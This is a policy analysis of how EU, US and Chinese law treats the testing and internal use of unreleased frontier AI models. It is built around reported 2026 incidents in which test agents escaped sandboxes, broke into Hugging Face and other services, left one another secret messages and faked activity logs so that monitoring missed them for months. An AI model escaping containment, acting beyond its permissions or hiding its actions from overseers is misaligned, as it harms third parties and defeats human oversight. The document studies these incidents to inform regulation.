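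In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, Küsters reaches much the same conclusion but regards it as a defect in the law. Article 2(8) exempts testing before release, and Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models on the market to report serious incidents. Küsters concludes that the most consequential AI security incident so far probably falls outside the reporting rules. The gap is structural because companies run their most demanding capability tests before release.

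This reading fits OpenAI's research model well, since both the exemption and the definition of a general-purpose model leave out research before market placement. It fits GPT-5.6 Sol badly because Article 2(8) exempts tests only "prior to" market placement. If Sol was on sale in the EU by 11 July, OpenAI's tests of it were outside the exemption. Even if the research model did most of the damage, as OpenAI could argue, that would not make the tests of Sol exempt. Küsters treats the case as involving an unreleased model and does not discuss Sol.

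Risto Uuk, head of European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, objects to any reading that creates a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. His argument is about the law's purpose, and its closest support in the text is the sentence in Article 2(8) that excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. However, that phrase refers to a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. OpenAI didn't plan to test anything on Hugging Face, and its agents weren't intended for breaking into it. Anthropic's case is a little closer to the definition because its tests had a live internet connection from the start, but Anthropic thought it was running a simulation.

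Uuk could rely more on the word "activity". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activities, and breaking into another company's servers is arguably none of these, even if the agents were being tested beforehand. OpenAI would answer that the agents were still trying to pass the test, so the attack was part of the test. A court might well side with Uuk, because a company can hardly extend its exemption to other people's property by losing control of an experiment.

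Even so, losing the exemption wouldn't be enough to make the Act apply. Its duties for general-purpose models begin only when a model is placed on the market. When the agents left OpenAI's systems, the attack may have stopped being exempt testing without triggering any legal duty.

A Commission official, speaking anonymously, told Euronews "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and Euronews noted that the incident affected customers in the EU. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, has raised the possibility that a model might break out of its test environment and enter the market on its own.

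This is the weakest of the arguments for applying the Act. Market placement requires someone to make a model available, and nobody made OpenAI's research model available to anyone. The model attacked Hugging Face, which never received a copy to use. The Act's description of systemic risk includes an effect on the market, but such an effect doesn't bring a model under the Act. The rule on AI systems whose output people use in the EU doesn't help much either, since the victim of a break-in is not using the output. According to Euronews, the Commission compares the escape to a virus leaving a laboratory. But a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses has to follow safety rules before anything gets out, and the official had just ruled out enforcement at that stage.

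The Commission gave MLex a different answer in September. It said that internal use of a model, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might constitute market placement, and that it would assess each incident separately. This is consistent with its 2025 guidelines. But every test of a model is an internal use of it. If testing alone counted as market placement, no testing could come before market placement, and Article 2(8) would have almost nothing to exempt.

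The theory is more plausible for a model that was already being used for other work. Suppose OpenAI's researchers had been using the unreleased model since June to write code for the company's products. On Pistillo's reading of Recital 97, that use would have placed the model on the market, at least if some of the researchers were in the EU, so the exemption would no longer have covered a test in July. The AI Office can establish this by asking what else the model was being used for that month and where. Lagodinsky told MLex that a case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty".

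### The argument from risk assessment

By December the Commission seemed to be considering a theory that depends on what a company did before the test, rather than on the escape having any special legal effect. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic already provide models that pose systemic risk, so both must assess and reduce such risks. A company that lets a hacking test reach the open internet may have done this badly.

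The text supports this theory more than any of the others. Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models, so the duty covers development. The Commission relies on a broad version of this duty, and told Soares that the obligations apply throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

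The argument is strong for Sol. If Sol was on the market, its provider had to consider what could go wrong when using it internally, and the Commission expects providers to prepare for dangers that include an AI agent attacking outside systems. The argument is harder to make for the research model. Article 55 covers the development of general-purpose models with systemic risk, but under Article 3(63) a model that its maker uses only for research before release doesn't count as a general-purpose model. OpenAI could therefore say that "development" refers to the earlier history of a model that did reach the market. A company would then have to answer for that history only if and when it released the model.

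The Commission's guidelines offer a partial way around this. They treat everything a provider builds from one large pre-training run as the same model, whether the provider builds it before or after release. If OpenAI built its research model from the same run as a product already on sale in the EU, the AI Office could argue that the model was on the market in July, even though nobody outside the company could use that version. This argument fails if the model came from a new run. The law could therefore cover one model but not another that is equally dangerous, because of how each was trained.

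Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that applying it to unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions". Gori compares the issue with EU product liability law, which lets a manufacturer plead that it lost control of a product unintentionally. With AI, regulators would have to decide whether it is enough for a company to say it never wanted the escape, or whether they should examine what it did to prevent one. Under the risk-assessment theory, they would examine the company's precautions. This theory also avoids a perverse result of the escape theory, under which a careless company would face no scrutiny if its model happened to stay inside the test environment.

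Scannell and Lagodinsky both think the law may need to change. Scannell considers it inadequate for frontier models, particularly in cybersecurity. Lagodinsky thinks the Act should be sufficient, but would update it if the broad reading of the exemption turned out to be correct. Lagodinsky thinks the risk arises when the technology becomes available at all, rather than when a company offers it to the public. That describes the hacking cases well, but it is not the trigger in Article 2(1).

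### Reporting an escape

As with the duty to assess risk, it is unclear when the duty to report incidents begins. Article 55 requires a report on a serious incident "without undue delay". The voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed in full, allows five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web points out that an incident such as the wiki takeover, which involved strange behaviour but no demonstrated damage, has no obvious deadline.

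OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, filed no report on RubyGems and sent a report on the wiki at an unknown date. Euractiv infers that the company may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. OpenAI may instead think that it owes no report on a model still in training, and have reported the Hugging Face attack out of caution or because Sol was involved. Its report doesn't show that the law required one, since a company can report an incident without conceding that it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The most obvious example would be an attack by an unreleased model acting alone. In the US, the transparency laws passed so far would not have covered these events, according to the head of the watchdog Midas Project, quoted by Fortune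 (2026).

### What the AI Office can do about it

The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and require a provider to reduce a risk. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing corrective measures or supplying incomplete information. The power to fine for incomplete information may be the most useful in the present cases. OpenAI and Anthropic both have other models on the EU market, so they can't easily dismiss the AI Office's questions as outside its authority, and an evasive reply could itself be an offence.

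Scannell told MLex that the Office cannot take a model off the market and that fines are the most it can impose. Soares and Benifei both say that the Act lets the Office have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The text supports them, although the Office would have to request these measures from the provider and fine it for refusing, so Scannell is right that enforcement depends on fines. In any case, a recall would not help with an unreleased model, because it was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin adds that a provider can simply say it has shut the model down and moved on to another. Pandit would rather have regulators use the promises in the Code of Practice and specify what they expect, for example that a company keep its models off the internet until it has fixed a safety problem. Such a condition would at least apply to test environments, where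 the accidents happen.

Timing is another obstacle, because the attack on Hugging Face, the use of RubyGems and the wiki, and the first three Anthropic break-ins all took place before the Commission's powers began on 2 August 2026. Providers' duties had applied since August 2025, so conduct in July 2026 could still have breached them, but the companies will probably object to fines for conduct that ended before anyone could impose them. A case about how the companies have assessed and controlled the same risks since 2 August 2026 would be safer.

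The Office is also small. In July the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff, and five members of the European Parliament had warned in May that its resources did not match its tasks. The Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Those models were publicly known. If a company had never announced a model, the Office would have to find out that it existed before it could ask for access.

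It also depends heavily on companies noticing their own accidents. Outside researchers found both the wiki and the RubyGems incidents. In the Hugging Face case, Küsters reports, OpenAI's monitoring missed the agents' coordination for about two months, until an unrelated outage exposed it. The Scientific Panel has told Virkkunen that many incidents may be going unreported. Küsters wants the Commission to use the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism to set out how companies should report serious incidents in testing before release. Küsters proposes aviation as a model, because independent investigators there examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified ones.

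## United States: vetoed, enacted and proposed rules on training and internal use

OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so a Californian rule on test environments would apply to them without the argument about market placement that the European Commission faces. California nearly got such a rule in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill whose duties began before training, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. New York then enacted the RAISE Act, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a frontier AI law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is before Congress but has not passed.

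Neither Californian text exempts scientific research as such. How much research escapes depends on what each law attaches to each stage of a model's life:

| Stage | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Security, a shutdown capability and a safety protocol before training starts | A published safety framework once a large company has begun training a frontier model | Registration before developing a frontier model in New York, plus a published framework | Duty to hand over code, data and weights on request |
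| Internal use | Risk assessment and safeguards before any use beyond training and evaluation | Review before "extensive" use, and confidential summaries to the state | Much the same as SB 53 | No enforcement |
| Release | The same duties as for internal use | Public transparency report | Public transparency report | Ban on release by developers that have not complied |

### SB 1047 and its evaluation clause

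The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, along with expensive fine-tuned versions of them. "Before beginning to initially train a covered model", a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to include tests for whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant roughly mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also had to address the risk that someone would use the model to create another covered model in a dangerous way, so the drafters already had automated AI research in mind.

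The duty to assess the model itself applied later, before a developer used the model "for a purpose not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of that model or offered it to the public. Using the model to comply with state or federal law didn't trigger the duty either. Before any other use or a public release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill prohibited both the use and the release.

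This was a pre-market exemption, but much narrower than Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act. Because of the word "exclusively", a company would have lost it as soon as staff used a model under test for ordinary work. The clause also covered only training and evaluating the model in question. A laboratory that had its new model write code for the next one would have been using it to train a different model, and would have had to do the risk assessment first. In the EU, that activity is the one that best fits the exclusion for models "used for research".

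Evaluation also had to be "reasonable", a word the bill didn't define. The state's attorney general could have argued that a hacking test with a route to the open internet was unreasonable. A model in testing was exempt only from the assessment. The security measures, the protocol and a general duty of reasonable care already applied before training began, and developers had to report a safety incident within 72 hours.

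The bill did not exempt universities. Its cost threshold was meant to keep academics outside its scope, and would have done so for anyone without $100 million to spend on a single model.

### The veto

Newsom's (2024) veto message objected mainly to the threshold, not to regulating training. Newsom wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. This criticism is reasonable, particularly for biological models, but it applies at least as well to SB 53, which Newsom signed. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserved its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

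Newsom also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. The EU classifies AI systems in roughly this way, which makes sense for software that screens job applicants. But a model still in testing has no deployment environment, so a law built on that principle would not have covered the accidents of 2026.

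Eight Californian members of Congress had urged the governor to act against the bill, calling its concerns "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told the site in September 2026 that they did not regret it. Khanna now wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning. Such regulation would apply during training, earlier in a model's development than most of what California eventually enacted.

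### What SB 53 requires for internal use

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as "to make a frontier model available to a third party". Giving outsiders access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model does not count, so a company can bring in testers such as METR without deploying it. A developer does not have to publish a transparency report on a model until it deploys that model. If this were SB 53's only requirement, the law would exempt internal use as completely as any law triggered by release.

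It requires more of large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", and how they protect the weights of unreleased models. The framework must also describe how they review their risk assessments when deciding to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally".

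The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets and reports to the Office. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition expressly includes risks from developing and storing a model.

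SB 53 does not define "extensively". Kwon and Casper suggest that it could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how deeply they integrate it or how heavily they rely on its output. Measured by headcount, a model that two hundred engineers try for a week is used more extensively than a single research agent with permission to launch training runs, but the agent is probably the greater danger.

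The word appears only in the item on reviewing assessments, so Kwon and Casper overstate its importance when they treat it as the threshold for internal-use obligations in general. The duties to manage risks from internal use and to send summaries have no such qualifier. A company that argues its internal use is modest can therefore put off the review, but it can't avoid those duties.

A larger weakness is that the state receives summaries only of the assessments a company decides to make. SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover but sets no minimum for how often or how thoroughly a company must test. A company violates the law if it breaks its published framework, so a company that promises less in its framework has fewer obligations.

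### Who is covered

The threshold of 10^26 operations counts post-training as well as the original training run, but it may still leave much uncovered. A model trained with less computation is not a frontier model under Californian law, however capable it is, and its developer does not have to produce a transparency report or internal-use summary for it.

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the computing threshold, but the model becomes a frontier model only once its training has passed that threshold. An early snapshot that staff already use may therefore not qualify.

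California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but only the legislature can adopt them. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the computation threshold by regulation.

SB 53 has no exemption for universities. A private university with a hospital can take in more than $500 million a year, so it would count as a large frontier developer if it trained a frontier model. The law treats federal work more generously. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, and its requirements do not apply where they strictly conflict with a developer's contract with a federal body.

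### Incidents, penalties and whistleblowers

A frontier developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. SB 53 recognises only four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
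- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the item on deception can apply before anyone gets hurt, and it has its own research exemption. The deception must take place "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exemption is sensible because researchers who test whether a model will deceive them should not have to file a report each time it does.

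Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only against large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has to report incidents but faces no fine under the law if it doesn't. For a first violation, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. Those penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but the attorney general could have sought an injunction in other cases.

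With so little outside inspection, much depends on employees reporting problems. SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But this protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer on another team who sees a model tampering with its logs has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 1047 would have protected all employees, including contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrower eligibility to late amendments.

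### SB 53's first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the Hugging Face attack in July was its first serious test. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law also did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the German wiki takeover, according to the same article.

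KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the result partly to the evaluation exclusion, which it says covers the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. A later investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks very much like deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring, and nobody had designed the test to provoke it.

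Snow could still be right, because the deception must also show materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could argue that stealing test answers is far less serious than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But a model that evades its developer's control and attacks another company displays two of the behaviours in the definition of catastrophic risk. Snow also spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings in late August, which strengthened the case for a report. The Office, however, told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

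State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and the bill's text largely supports him. Its list of safety incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", and it did not exclude evaluations or require injuries. The incident did have to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have argued that the attack did not qualify. A report within 72 hours would not have stopped the attack, but the state would have learned of it directly from OpenAI, and the company would have needed working security and shutdown measures before it trained the model.

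Nobody outside the state government can tell whether companies are sending their internal-use summaries, because the summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. The Office's first annual report, due from January 2027, must cover incidents but need not cover the summaries. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

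The most specific allegation of a breach concerns a released model. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a claim by the watchdog Midas Project that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but did not publish them. If the claim is correct, this is the kind of case SB 53 handles best, because the law requires a large developer to follow its own framework and summarise the resulting assessments when it releases a model. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has separately announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

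The attack also changed some positions. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August it said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). LAist (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the vetoed bill. The agencies will need legal authority outside SB 53 for much of this, because SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services adopt only regulations that recognise equivalent federal rules on incident reporting.

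Newsom also approved two AI auditing laws that month, AB 1405 and SB 813. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes them as creating a framework of state-recognised auditors and independent verification organisations. SB 1047 would have required every developer of a covered model to hire an outside auditor each year from 2026.

### New York's university exemption and register

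The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature originally passed it in 2025, did not count accredited colleges and universities as large developers to the extent that they were engaged in academic research. California never had such an institutional exemption. Because the exemption covered only academic research, a university that sold access to a model could not have relied on it for that business.

The 2025 bill also addressed an obvious way around the exemption, in which a university trains a model and a company then takes it over. If a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a model, the recipient would have become the large developer and taken on the duties. This rule would have covered an outright sale, but apparently not a licence or a joint project in which the university kept some of the rights. University research reaches companies more often through licences and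 joint projects than through outright sales.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. Kwon and Casper review the resulting text section by section and mention no exemption for universities, but they focus on companies' internal use, so this is only weak evidence that the exemption was removed. Whether it was removed matters little for now, because training a model above the threshold is so expensive.

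Kwon and Casper find that the two state laws treat internal use almost identically, and that both use the word "extensively" without defining it. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, but has no whistleblower protections equivalent to California's. The shorter deadline would not have helped with the Hugging Face attack if New York's officials had judged the attack's seriousness as California's did.

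New York's main addition is a register, which requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. This requirement can apply before training, earlier than any other in the enacted laws described here. However, the Act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". A model that a company trains and uses only in San Francisco would fall outside it until release, much as a model that never reaches European staff may fall outside the EU AI Act.

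### The federal bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Evaluators would look for dangers including scheming and loss of control, which can arise from internal use as much as from release.

The bill defines a covered developer as anyone who develops an advanced AI system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". Covered developers would have to take part in the programme and provide materials on request, even if they had released nothing. Kwon and Casper think a company with a large model for automating its own research would arguably be covered, if that research counts as use in commerce. The research probably does count if the company sells AI products across the country.

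The bill's ban applies only to deployment, which the bill defines as releasing a system or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer". A company that refused to cooperate could not lawfully release its model, but it could keep using the model to design others. The ban would be a weak threat if the model was worth more to the company in internal use than as a product. A simple amendment extending the ban to internal use would remove most of the mismatch between the bill's broad duty and its narrow sanction.

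### Three gaps in oversight

Kwon and Casper group the weaknesses of these laws into three gaps. One is what they call scope ambiguity, and the word "extensively" and the federal definition of "deploy" are both examples.

The laws require assessments at fixed moments, but internal models change continuously. Suppose a company assesses a model in January. Throughout February its engineers fine-tune the model on the company's code, connect it to more tools and let it work with other agents. By March the model is considerably more capable, but no single change was large enough to count as substantial, a judgment both state laws leave to the company. Unless the company had repeated its assessment, its quarterly summary in March could still describe the January model. Public products have version numbers and release dates to prompt a new assessment, whereas an internal model may go from experiment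 to indispensable tool without anyone deciding that it should.

The remaining gap is that regulators need to know what a company has built to tell whether the law applies, but they can demand that information only once they know that it does. New York's register addresses arguably the easier part of this problem, because everyone already knows which companies train the largest models in the United States. Officials don't know which unreleased models those companies have, and the register does not require companies to list them.

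Officials could learn more from California's summaries, but SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect the tests behind them. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They describe SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks and empowering government bodies to verify what companies claim. The statute does leave companies to manage risks, but for verification the state relies on a ban on materially false statements, the threat of a lawsuit and whatever whistleblowers report. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs stronger evaluation, fuller reporting of serious incidents and a response to AI that automates its own development.

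### Pre-emption and voluntary testing

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in September 2026, according to Mission Local. General criminal law applies to research, however. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the Hugging Face attack deliberately, it would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The act has no exemption for AI tests, but it punishes intentional break-ins, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended one.

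The federal government could still displace the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state statute without an act of Congress or a court ruling. WilmerHale reports that leading AI executives met Trump in Washington at the end of September 2026 and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight. In November Singer and colleagues still treated SB 53 as in force and the federal position as undecided.

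SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The Office of Emergency Services may also accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of California's if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. That standard can be a guidance document, and it need not require any report to California. A developer that opts for the federal standard violates SB 53 if it then fails to meet that standard. California could therefore make voluntary federal guidance binding on the companies that choose it, if a federal agency writes guidance strict enough to qualify.

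Federal testing of models is also voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, whose guidance Newsom cited in the veto message a month later. The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. These agreements can give officials access to a model before its release, earlier than the public transparency reports under SB 53. But a company breaks no federal law by declining to take part, and it can keep a research model it never plans to release out of the tests.

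## China: rules that start when a service is offered to the public

Chinese law is clearer about unreleased models than EU or US law because it explicitly exempts them. The main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued with six other bodies in July 2023. The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public", in the English wording of AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

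The exemption in Article 2 depends on whether the public gets a service, so it is both a pre-market and an internal-use exemption. The clause names kinds of organisation, as an institutional exemption would, but the list in the Chinese original, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), includes enterprises and ends with "etc.", so practically any organisation qualifies. The clause has none of the conditions in the EU clauses. The work need not be scientific, there is no exception for testing in real-world conditions, and a company can use a model internally for years without losing the exemption. Pistillo's question of whether a company's own use brings a system under the law therefore hardly arises.

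According to Open Legal Blog Archive's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023), the Measures don't define use by "the public", and regulators will probably decide case by case. A broad reading could shrink the exemption. A chatbot for a company's own engineers is clearly outside the Measures, but a trial with 20,000 invited testers or a university assistant open to every student is harder to classify. A company that serves only customers abroad also appears to be exempt.

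### The April 2023 draft

The regulator's first draft, published on 11 April 2023, covered those who develop or use generative AI products to serve the public in China. Han Kun's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, shows that the final version dropped the word for developing. The final version also added the exemption. PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) adds that the draft would have covered indirect providers, while the final version covers only those who serve the public directly.

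The change probably mattered little to a laboratory that offered no service to the public, because even the draft applied only to those that did. It mattered more to a laboratory building a model for later release, since the draft could have attached duties to the development work. In *平衡与发展*, an analysis from the same law firm, 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) write that the final text greatly reduced the compliance burden at the development stage. They also expected it to reassure the many companies that were adopting generative AI internally to make staff more efficient.

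Both kinds of relief are reasonable for a firm whose staff use a chatbot to draft memos. But Article 2 doesn't distinguish that chatbot from an agent that designs the firm's next model, and no such agent existed in 2023. The regulator evidently meant to be generous. The Future of Privacy Forum, which also compared the two versions, found three new articles favourable to business, one of which provides for "tolerant and cautious" management of generative AI.

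### What a public launch sets off

Article 17 of the Measures requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning roughly that it could sway public opinion or bring people together to act. 解 and 赵 (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, call these two steps the core regulatory requirements. As an early sign of how strictly the requirements would be applied, they report that on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps with ChatGPT-related services because they lacked the permits to operate in China.

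By 30 June 2025 the regulator had registered 439 generative AI services, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025). Local offices had recorded another 233 applications that call on a registered model instead of their own. This gives officials a good list of public services, but they can't use it to find a model that its developer has never offered to the public.

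Most of China's AI rules focus on services. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) traces this focus from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms to the 2026 rules on humanlike companions. The rules on deep synthesis (AI-generated or altered media), in force since January 2023, also cover firms that supply the technology behind a service, but only because someone is using that technology to run an online service.

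Some of the duties affect work done before launch. A provider must take its training data from lawful sources and respect privacy and copyright law, which it can't arrange on the day of launch. A national standard on the basic safety of generative AI services adds detail. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University notes in the introduction to its translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, that the final standard includes much more than an earlier draft did about procedures for keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. The standard is formally only a recommendation, but a company that wants its service registered has good reason to follow it.

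These duties apply before a launch, but only if the company plans to release the model to the public. A company planning a March release, for example, has to collect its data properly the previous summer. Because the duties concern data, they don't restrict what a laboratory does with a finished model before its release.

### Content or dangerous capabilities?

The tests at launch deal mainly with content. The standard sorts the risks into five groups: material that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. The February 2024 technical document that preceded it called for companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of a sample of answers were acceptable. Testing what a model will say to a member of the public doesn't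 measure whether it can break into a network if someone gives it tools and a week to try.

A content test has some value against misuse because it may catch a public chatbot that explains how to build a bomb. But a model can pass by refusing to answer, and a helpful-only version inside the company would not refuse. Two models with the same score could therefore have very different capabilities.

Newer projects widen the tests only somewhat. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that the authorities have begun building a safety benchmark for large models, aimed at concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. In July 2026 the regulator published a second draft of its general rules for internet services, revised in light of the amended Cybersecurity Law. According to Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026), the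 draft has a new section on AI services that includes stronger responses to "larger" AI safety risks, which could eventually cover dangerous capabilities. However, Article 2 of the draft, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026), again limits the rules to internet information services, so they would not cover a model without users.

### Ethics review before the work begins

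China does have binding rules on AI research, but they come from the science ministries, not the internet regulator. The Measures for the Ethical Review of Science and Technology, in force on a trial basis since December 2023, require organisations to review risky research through their own ethics committees. For seven kinds of work, outside experts must then review the committee's decision. Four of the seven concern biology and medicine, including the synthesis of new species and changes to the genes of human embryos, and the other three concern AI.

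In 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments issued separate measures for AI, also on a trial basis. Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* dates their adoption to 20 March, and the ministry announced them on 3 April. They took effect when they were issued. According to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, they cover AI research and development in China that "may pose ethical risks or challenges" to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Companies and universities have the same duties, whether or not anyone ever offers the result to the public.

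Suppose a company in Shanghai plans an agent that finds flaws in software. If the work poses such a risk, the project's leader must first apply to the company's ethics committee, or to an outside service centre if the company has no suitable committee. The application describes the algorithms, data sources, funding, test methods and expected uses, and includes a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five committee members meet and normally have 30 days to decide. They consider, among other things, whether the system would hold up in "open environments", whether users can intervene in its operation and whether its logs let people trace what happened. After approval, they check the project at least once a year and can suspend or stop it.

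These questions are sensible to ask before a hacking test. They come earlier than anything in the enacted EU or US rules except New York's register and California's duty to publish a safety framework. A committee that considered "open environments" carefully could have asked about the routes to outside systems that agents used in the 2026 break-outs.

The second review is stricter, but the list of work that needs it is short:

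- human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
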